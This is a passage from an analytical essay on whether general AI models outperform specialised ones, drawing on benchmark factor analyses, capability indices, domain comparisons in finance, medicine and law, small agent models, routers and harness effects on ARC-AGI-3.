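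They then trained a single student on answers that it wrote itself. For each token, training compares the probabilities q that the student gave with the probabilities p from a teacher, and reduces

Σ q(token) × ln(q(token) / p(token)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero when student and teacher agree, and large when the student gives a high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Because the student practises on its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. This may also help to protect its other abilities, as it seemed to do in the reinforcement learning that Huan and colleagues tested.

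DeepSeek's method supports training specialists to develop skills, then running one general model. Users get the skills of several specialists at the cost per token of one model, and the developer doesn't need a router to match each question to a field. DeepSeek may have trained the specialists separately for convenience, because teams can work at the same time and design rewards without affecting one another. The separate training doesn't prove that the fields would have interfered with one another in a single model, and Cheng and colleagues saw little interference when they trained one model on six fields.

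Distillation also can't increase the amount a student can store. DeepSeek's specialists all start from a pretrained model that already holds most of the facts they use, and they mainly add skill in using those facts. But sixteen specialists that had each filled their parameters with obscure facts from a different field would know more than a student the size of one specialist could store. The developer would then have to enlarge the student, keep the specialists, or move the facts into a collection the student can search.

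## Does ability rise evenly across fields?

A general model that matches a set of specialists on average could still be excellent in some fields and poor in others. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, give some idea of how often this happens. If the models that do best on one benchmark also do best on nearly all the others, training may be building an ability that carries over between fields, which would be evidence against Drexler's view. Large gaps between fields would support his worry about the "qualitative diversity" of human knowledge.

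### Reducing many scores to a few

Imagine a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis looks for a few weighted sums of the columns that capture most of the differences between models. It first subtracts each benchmark's average, so that x_mb is how far model m is above or below the average on benchmark b. It then chooses weights w_b, whose squares add up to 1, to make

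S_m = Σ w_b × x_mb

vary as much as possible from model to model. This sum is the first component. The share it explains is its variance divided by the total variance of all the columns. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks, which covered areas including general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while the second emphasised mathematics and programming. Within a model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, so each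 tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount.

Studies of newer models mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a share of 79.4% for leading models, and no second component larger than random data would produce.

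These figures are about what we would expect if benchmarks simply tend to agree on which models are better. When n benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component explains

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

of the variance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks gave. With 15 benchmarks, this would give a share of about 75%. The correlations were nearly as high between categories such as mathematics and coding as within them.

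The exact share depends a lot on which benchmarks are included. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. But the same study reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This may be partly because most models recent enough to have been tested on MMLU-Pro already scored close to full marks on HumanEval. The share also depends on the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an older analysis of 29 models in which factors could correlate with one another. The analysis found three factors, and the largest, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the variance that the tests shared.

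### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models have taken only a few of the available benchmarks, so nobody can compare them by averaging their scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale with

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to the recall of references. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They estimated the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should therefore score about 31% and GPT-5 about 79%.

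Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A fitting program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the actual scores. Two models that never took the same test can share a scale, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores arrive. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The unit is arbitrary too, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 on this scale.

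A single number predicts scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average among benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the index is poorly suited to detecting diminishing returns. Epoch AI says that the scale is linear, so a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection seems right to me, because replacing σ with a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, turning a steady trend into a slowing one.

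The index also can't show how general models compare with specialised ones. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their own field.

### Why do scores rise together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

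The earlier example, in which a model's score in each field is √(C/n), shows why. A developer with four times the budget gets twice the score in every field, so the first component would explain all the differences between the models even though there is no transfer.

Epoch AI notes that correlations between benchmarks also tend to be higher when the models span a wide range of release dates. Some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. A better test of transfer would compare models with the same training computation and release date to see whether those trained on more chemistry also did better at law.

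Benchmarks are also more alike than fields are. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. A set of tests that hardly covers nursing, agronomy or contract law can't show that ability in those fields rises with the rest.

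Even a perfect correlation between scores in two fields wouldn't mean that ability rises evenly. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 75% and 90% in chemistry, but 10%, 11% and 12% in law. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on how high each set starts or how fast it rises.

There is some evidence of separate abilities behind the common factor. When Epoch AI analysed a larger and patchier collection of benchmarks, the first component explained only about half the variance. Models scored highly on the second component if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming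 job over many steps, but this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

This component was on the edge of statistical significance, so Epoch AI treats it as only slight evidence for the contingent world. But *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also found real differences beyond the common factor. Across 14 models and 950 metrics, the first component explained 80% of the variance, and the typical remaining error was about three times the measurement error. The remaining variance was spread over many small components, roughly as one would expect if each field had some knowledge and habits of its own.

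### Mathematics and everything else

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, is one of the hardest mathematics tests. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

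The best score that month on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam was about 61%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes the test as 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The best score had risen quickly here too, from 8.3% at the launch in January 2025 to 48.4% in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

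The overall score on Humanity's Last Exam can't establish whether models have mastered mathematics and lag behind in other fields. 전 (2026) reported in *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* that mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. If the share is the same among the text-only questions, a model with an overall score of 61% could have got 90% in mathematics and 41% in everything else, or 61% in both.

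The organisers' choice of questions makes subjects harder to compare. They rejected any question that the models of the time could answer. In subjects where those models were strong, only unusually hard questions survived, so the exam partly hides any unevenness in ability that existed at the start. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, they also removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search. As a result, the exam tests a good deal of knowledge that is rare in training text.

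*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now lists the full exam as a legacy test and uses a selection of 1,000 questions instead, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Separate scores for the two halves would be more informative than the old total, because more computation and better training seem to improve reasoning much faster than recall of obscure facts.

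### Tests of many fields

*SuperGPQA* (2025) allows a finer comparison by testing models in 285 graduate disciplines. With so many disciplines, large gaps can arise by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 60% in every discipline, and each had 100 questions, its best score would typically be more than 25 points above its worst. One model's scores would therefore look very uneven even if its knowledge weren't. Gaps that recur across many models are less likely to be due to chance, though they might only mean that the questions in some disciplines are harder.

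Factual recall seems to be less uniform than the common factor suggests. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, tests it without tools in six broad areas, and the top models in those areas came from three laboratories. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the best overall accuracy at launch, at 39%, but when they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81% of the time and Grok 4 64% of the time, instead of admitting that they didn't know. That difference matters to a user who needs reliable answers in an obscure field.

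Tests of practical work have a different problem. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations and compares a model's work with that of experienced professionals, so every occupation has a similar human standard. Artificial Analysis's version, GDPval-AA, instead compares models with one another and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Elo ratings for each occupation could show which model is best at accountancy, but not whether models are better at accountancy than at nursing.

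Leading models also still fail at some things that nearly everyone can do, even though they excel at hard tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The test exaggerates these weaknesses somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong in a trial.

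### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure unevenness directly. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its framework divides intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which researchers developed from a century of human intelligence tests.

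| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, but none came from speed or either of the long-term memory abilities. The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so Hendrycks and colleagues' profile doesn't cover later models.

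The total also depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however fast it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes to score the same profiles with

((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where each x is the score for one ability, as a fraction of the maximum, and a lower p penalises weaknesses more heavily. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. When p is 0.5, GPT-5 gets 49% and GPT-4 only 15%. As p approaches 0, both scores fall to zero, because neither model could store long-term memories. A low p seems appropriate for work in which one weak ability ruins the result, and a high p for work that people can divide into separate tasks.

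The profile measures breadth of knowledge less well than it appears to. A single general knowledge score covers law, chemistry, medicine and history, and the questions test only what most well-educated people know. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the combined expertise of all such people, which is what Drexler had in mind. GPT-5 could therefore score 9 out of 10 for knowledge without knowing most of what specialists know.

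The zero for storing memories is more relevant, because it concerns acquisition, and more fields in the original training would not fix it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar profile of ten faculties, with each score ranked against those of a sample of people. This would make scores for different faculties easier to compare, but the paper's profiles are hypothetical.

### What explains the gaps?

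Developers can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. This fits the rise in mathematics from 4 to 10 in the profile, and the saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4. It is less clear how far the gains spread to other fields. Models trained this way in one field improved in some others but gained little on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

Mathematics and programming also have plenty of training text and are commercial priorities for most developers, so these explanations are hard to separate. The amount of training text probably matters most for obscure facts, since models recall references better on topics with more published work. It matters less for vision, because descriptions of pictures are a poor substitute for seeing them.

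Differences between leading models show developers' priorities most clearly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, but worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These developers could all draw on much the same public text, so different priorities seem to explain the results better than a shortage of material.

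Some of the gaps come from the tests themselves. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. If the whole exam had errors at that rate, a model that answered everything correctly would score only about 84%. Such errors could account for up to 16 of the 37 points between the two headline scores, though the physics questions weren't a random sample. An error rate that high is also hard to reconcile with Live Science's report that human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

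Epoch AI also addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its June 2026 page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-6 Astra's score is from the corrected version, so comparing it with a score on the original Humanity's Last Exam exaggerates the gap.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed that exam and found that error rates also differ between subjects. If 5% of the answer key were wrong in one field and 20% in another, a perfect model would appear to be 15 points worse in the second. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors in other benchmarks too, and traces some of them to faulty answers copied from older tests.

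I suspect bad questions explain some of the difference between mathematics and other fields, but not most of it. They can't explain why models do poorly with pictures, or why different developers' models have different strengths.

### What would show diminishing returns to breadth?

Uneven scores are not in themselves evidence for Drexler's prediction. A general model may be weak in agronomy because it had little agronomy in training, and a specialist with the same material might be just as weak. To tell the difference, a developer would need to train a series of general models on 10, 20, 40 and 80 fields, increasing the total computation in proportion, and a specialist for each field with an equal share of that computation. The quantity to plot is

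penalty(n) = the average, over n fields, of (specialist's score − general model's score).

A positive penalty that grows with n would support Drexler's prediction. The fields should include some that have little in common, with enough checked questions in each to distinguish a real penalty from chance.

Two published studies come close to this, but neither added new fields. Longpre and colleagues added languages, and Seto and colleagues varied how finely they divided the same body of text.

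Scores from finished commercial models are a poor substitute, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training material. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't practised, to see whether the results still follow the common factor. But nobody outside the laboratories can tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

Developers' spending records might be more revealing than any benchmark. In the contingent world Epoch AI describes, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so scores can keep rising in all fields for as long as the money lasts. A developer that recorded what it spent on data and training for each new field could see whether the fiftieth cost more than the fifth to bring to the same standard. A lower cost would probably mean that transfer was helping. If the fiftieth cost more, and a specialist could reach that standard for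 less, that would be the diminishing returns Drexler describes.

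## Have general models replaced specialised ones in today's AI services?

Few developers publish what it costs them to add each new field, but it is easier to see which models people pay for. If breadth made models much worse, customers who need only one field would buy a specialist model for it, but they now have fairly little reason to do so for work that is mostly reading and writing.

### Finance, medicine and law

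In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from documents the company had collected over 40 years (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). GPT-4 came out the same month. Xianzhi Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a test of conversations about figures in company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%, but BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of people and companies.

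This wasn't a comparison at equal computation. BloombergGPT trained on about 569 billion tokens, which comes to

6 × 50 billion × 569 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI has never disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around a hundred times higher. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether breadth makes a model worse. It does show why specialised models struggle commercially, since a developer that sells one model to every field can spread the cost of training over all its customers, while Bloomberg had only its own customers to spread it over. A general model can win in the market even if a specialised model with the same training budget would have been better.

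In the best-known medical comparison, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. For each question, their software showed GPT-4 five similar questions with known answers and explanations that GPT-4 had written. It then asked the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. GPT-4 scored 90.2%, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. But Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with some additional training, and GPT-4 had help from software that chose medical examples for it, so the test did not compare a purely general system with a purely specialised one.

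By 2025 the main advantage of medical models was their lower cost. Google's MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter version of its general Gemma model, scored 87.7% on MedQA. According to Google, this was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, at about a tenth of the running cost. MedQA's exam questions leave out most of what doctors do, so a three-point gap could correspond to a larger or smaller difference in a clinic.

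In law, the advantage of specialised services may be their access to documents. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared ChatGPT with three legal research services in October 2025. ChatGPT, which could search the web, was about as accurate as the legal services, but they cited more authoritative sources. This is probably due more to their legal databases than to any special skill in the underlying models.

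### How much does specialised training recover?

The most recent comparison uses terminal tasks, which require a model to type commands, for example to repair a program or set up a server, and to respond to the computer's output. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared three models on two sets of these tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.5-9B is a small general model with about 9 billion parameters. Tmax-9B is the same model after further training on terminal tasks. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest general models whose weights anyone can download.

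| Model | TBLite, one attempt | TBLite, at least one success in 32 attempts | Terminal-Bench 2.1, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 21.6% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 31.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 62.3% |

Specialised training closed about 43% of the gap between the small and large general models on TBLite, but only 24% on the harder tasks. On TBLite, it seems to have made the small model more reliable without widening the range of tasks it could solve, since the untuned version did just as well with 32 attempts. On the harder set, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% of tasks within 32 attempts, against 56.2% for the untuned version, so the training may have taught it something new.

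From these numbers, it seems a specialist has to be fairly close in size to a general model before its narrower training can make up for being smaller. A developer could fine-tune GLM-5.2 on terminal tasks too, and the result would probably beat all three.

User preferences also favour general models. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon ranked first both overall and in coding for 12 to 18 October 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Every other model in the coding top ten also belonged to a general family, mostly Anthropic's Claude. The votes measure what people like rather than what is correct, and many of the coding scores are too close to separate the models. Still, a coding specialist with a large advantage would presumably rank near the top.

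### Proteins and weather

Specialist networks still lead in predicting protein structures and the weather. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its amino acid sequence. It learned from structures that laboratories had already determined. Papers about protein folding contain few of these atomic coordinates, so training a general language model on them would provide little of the data it needs to make the same predictions.

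The weather shows how much the required output matters. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) described a network called GraphCast in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. It divides the globe into about 1.04 million points and predicts 227 quantities at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights. One prediction, covering six hours, therefore contains

1.04 million × 227 ≈ 236 million numbers.

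GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in 40 six-hour steps, which takes under a minute on a single chip. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

If a language model could write each number as a single token, one step of the forecast would fill a leading model's context window of about a million tokens more than 200 times. At Gemini 4 Argon's price of $10 per million output tokens, the whole forecast would cost about $94,000, even if every number were right. In practice, a language model would write a program or call GraphCast instead.

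These examples partly answer Drexler's question about what inputs and outputs a general system should have. Text suits a surprising range of jobs, including many that people considered separate in 2019. It works badly for others, usually when the data are measurements and the output is a huge array of numbers that must be produced many times a day with little computation. A future network might take in text, proteins and weather together, but the benefit of combining them would have to justify using a model larger than GraphCast to forecast the weather.

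Specialist networks can also do very well commercially without competing with general models. If a chemist asks a chatbot about a protein and the chatbot calls AlphaFold, the service uses both kinds of model. The general model interprets the question and explains the result, and AlphaFold predicts the structure.

### Small models as components

Small language models could fill a similar role inside services that handle text. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that agent developers rely far too much on large general models. It defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

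Belcak and colleagues base their case on the tasks agents use models for. An agent that books meetings might use a model thousands of times to extract a date from an email and return it in a fixed format. The task doesn't require knowledge of medieval history, and a model that occasionally uses a different format will break the program. Belcak and colleagues say that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning it can take only a few GPU-hours.

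The paper also describes how to replace a large general model with small specialised ones. A developer first runs the agent with the large model and records each call, with private information removed. An algorithm groups similar calls, and the developer fine-tunes a small model for each common group, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The large model's answers can serve as the training material. The developer repeats the process as the agent's work changes.

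Belcak and colleagues estimated what share of the model calls in three open-source agents small specialised models could handle. Their estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These are judgements based on what the agents do, and the researchers reported no test of replacing the calls.

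Even if the estimates are right, the savings have a limit. When small models take over a share f of the calls and cost r times less per call, the agent's running cost falls to

1 − f + f/r

of the original. With f at 60% and r at 20, that is 43%. Making the small models free would only bring it down to 40%, because the remaining calls still go to the large model. The true saving is probably smaller, since the calls that need a large model are likely to be the long ones.

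The most common objection to using small models is that large models understand language better, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that agents break complex work into parts so simple that deep understanding hardly matters. But something still has to break the work up, and that seems to benefit from broad knowledge. They partly accept this, since they recommend calling large models sparingly, for tasks that require general reasoning. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) reaches much the same position, with small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases.

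Another objection is that specialised models can leave machines idle. A provider can keep its processors busy all day with one popular general model, but a specialised model for an uncommon task may sit unused in memory. Belcak and colleagues concede that the cost of idle machines could cancel the savings, depending on the case, but they expect better scheduling software to help.

Small models can also call tools that have plausible names but don't exist, and the rest of the agent may then fail, as *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for small-model agents, compresses prompts and manages memory because small models follow instructions less well, reason less deeply and have shorter context windows. Developers may solve many of these problems, but doing so takes extra engineering work.

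### Can a small model tell when it needs help?

To save money, a service would ideally try a small model first and use a large one only when necessary. This requires a person or a system to detect when the small model has failed.

Suvarna and colleagues gave models 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each terminal task and asked them to pick one that had succeeded. On TBLite, a random pick would be right 42.0% of the time and a perfect judge 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B picked a successful attempt 54.2% of the time, Tmax-9B 55.4% and GLM-5.2 64.6%. A single attempt by GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8% of the time, so choosing from the small model's 32 attempts gave worse results, whichever of the three models chose. If each attempt by Qwen3.5-9B cost a twentieth as much as one by GLM-5.2, the 32 attempts would also cost 1.6 times as much as the single one, not counting the judging.

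The models also estimated their chances of success before starting. All three were overconfident on TBLite, GLM-5.2 by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On one task, which involved a server that checks users' credentials, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. A service that relied on Qwen3.5-9B's estimate would have kept the task on that model and got it wrong.

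The experiment included only three models, two of them closely related, and the judges read records of the attempts without running any tests. When a program can check the result, as it often can in coding, choosing among attempts is easy, and cheap models look much better. Extracting dates from emails is also far easier than repairing a server. The experiment gives reason to doubt that small models can identify jobs that are too hard for them, but they may still work well on jobs where someone has already tested them.

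### Routers and model sizes

The largest services use several models, but they mostly divide the work by difficulty and price. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router to choose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, which describes the system and its safety tests, the router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.

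None of these models specialised in law or chemistry. A router that sends easy legal and chemical questions to one model and hard ones to another implies that difficulty matters more than subject, at least for the questions people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it planned to merge the models' abilities into a single model.

Many users objected when the router replaced the models they were used to, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. The router also increased the use of reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of people using them rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

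In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router that automatically switched between models for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant model their default. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI said the affected users preferred ordinary chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said slow answers had reduced daily users, and adds that reasoning models are expensive to run. All three reasons could be true, but none concerns how well the router chose models.

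The router chose a model by subject in one case, sending conversations that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed for them. When OpenAI removed the router, it justified the change partly by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests. If so, the general model had improved enough to replace specialised models in these conversations.

Developers also sell the same family in several sizes, and the cheap ones can be surprisingly close. On Arena's coding list, Gemini 4 Argon has a rating of 1,562 and costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash has 1,525 and costs 6 cents and 20 cents. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters should prefer Argon's answer in

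1 / (1 + 10^(−37/400)) ≈ 55%

of comparisons. That is a small advantage for output that costs 50 times as much, although the votes may understate differences that appear only in long or difficult jobs. The cheap model is a general one too, so a developer who wants to save money doesn't necessarily have to give up breadth.

Some model variants are for a single field, such as 3.8 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity version that Google released together with Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. OpenAI divides its service differently, by limiting who may use some abilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The company claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that this one model leads in cybersecurity, science, software engineering, computer use and professional work. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, against 78.5% for its predecessor,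 GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, but OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions for selected users.

### The software around the model

A general model's results can depend heavily on the software that runs it. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test developed from the visual puzzles that Chollet designed to measure skill acquisition. A system plays simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so it must discover the controls, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. People can solve all the games. The score compares how many moves the system and people need, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the system solved 60% of the games.

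A harness is the software that shows a model each screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, compared two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. The Standard harness treats every developer's models alike and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The scores and the cost of running the games, to the nearest thousand dollars, were as follows.

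| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored at the highest effort without the adapter. Using the adapter also cost less at every effort level. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter, perhaps because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work everything out again after each move.

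OpenAI had already found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

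TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared scores from different harnesses: Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

The adapter contains no specialist model and no knowledge of the games. It gives a general model access to its own earlier reasoning, which is closer to fixing the model's memory than to dividing its work among specialists. Drexler might still welcome these results, because he thought of AI as services built from many parts.

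Another of ARC Prize's experiments looks much more like Drexler's proposal. When Astra could write and run code, it built separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to fight, to predict patrols, and to check its predictions against what happened. While playing, Astra was doing on a small scale what Drexler's service for developing new services would do.

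Software of this kind helps other models as well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026, before Astra's release. In Tycho, a general model can call a separate builder to write and test a working simulation of a game. Anyone can study the public games beforehand, so this score is weaker evidence than one on games that ARC Prize keeps private. A small open-source model that played by writing Python won the first of the year's milestone prizes.

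ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. But the score is good evidence of skill acquisition on a small scale. Astra learned many unfamiliar games with one set of weights, and in the adapter it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. However, learning a game in an afternoon is a much smaller task than learning contract law, and the weights don't retain what the model learned.

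### Did AI become more unified?

The critic whose 2023 post faulted Drexler for neglecting foundation models also made an economic argument, using hypothetical numbers. If automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate them slowly, one after another. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion, and once the model exists, companies have little reason to wait before automating the rest. A shared model can therefore cost less overall than separate systems, even if adapting it is expensive.

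The critic still expected specialisation, because general models cost more to run. After fine-tuning a model for translation, a developer would want to shrink it as far as possible, though a model that did a chief executive's job might need all its breadth. This prediction has been fairly accurate. MedGemma and the small models that Belcak and colleagues recommend are general models that developers have adapted to save money.

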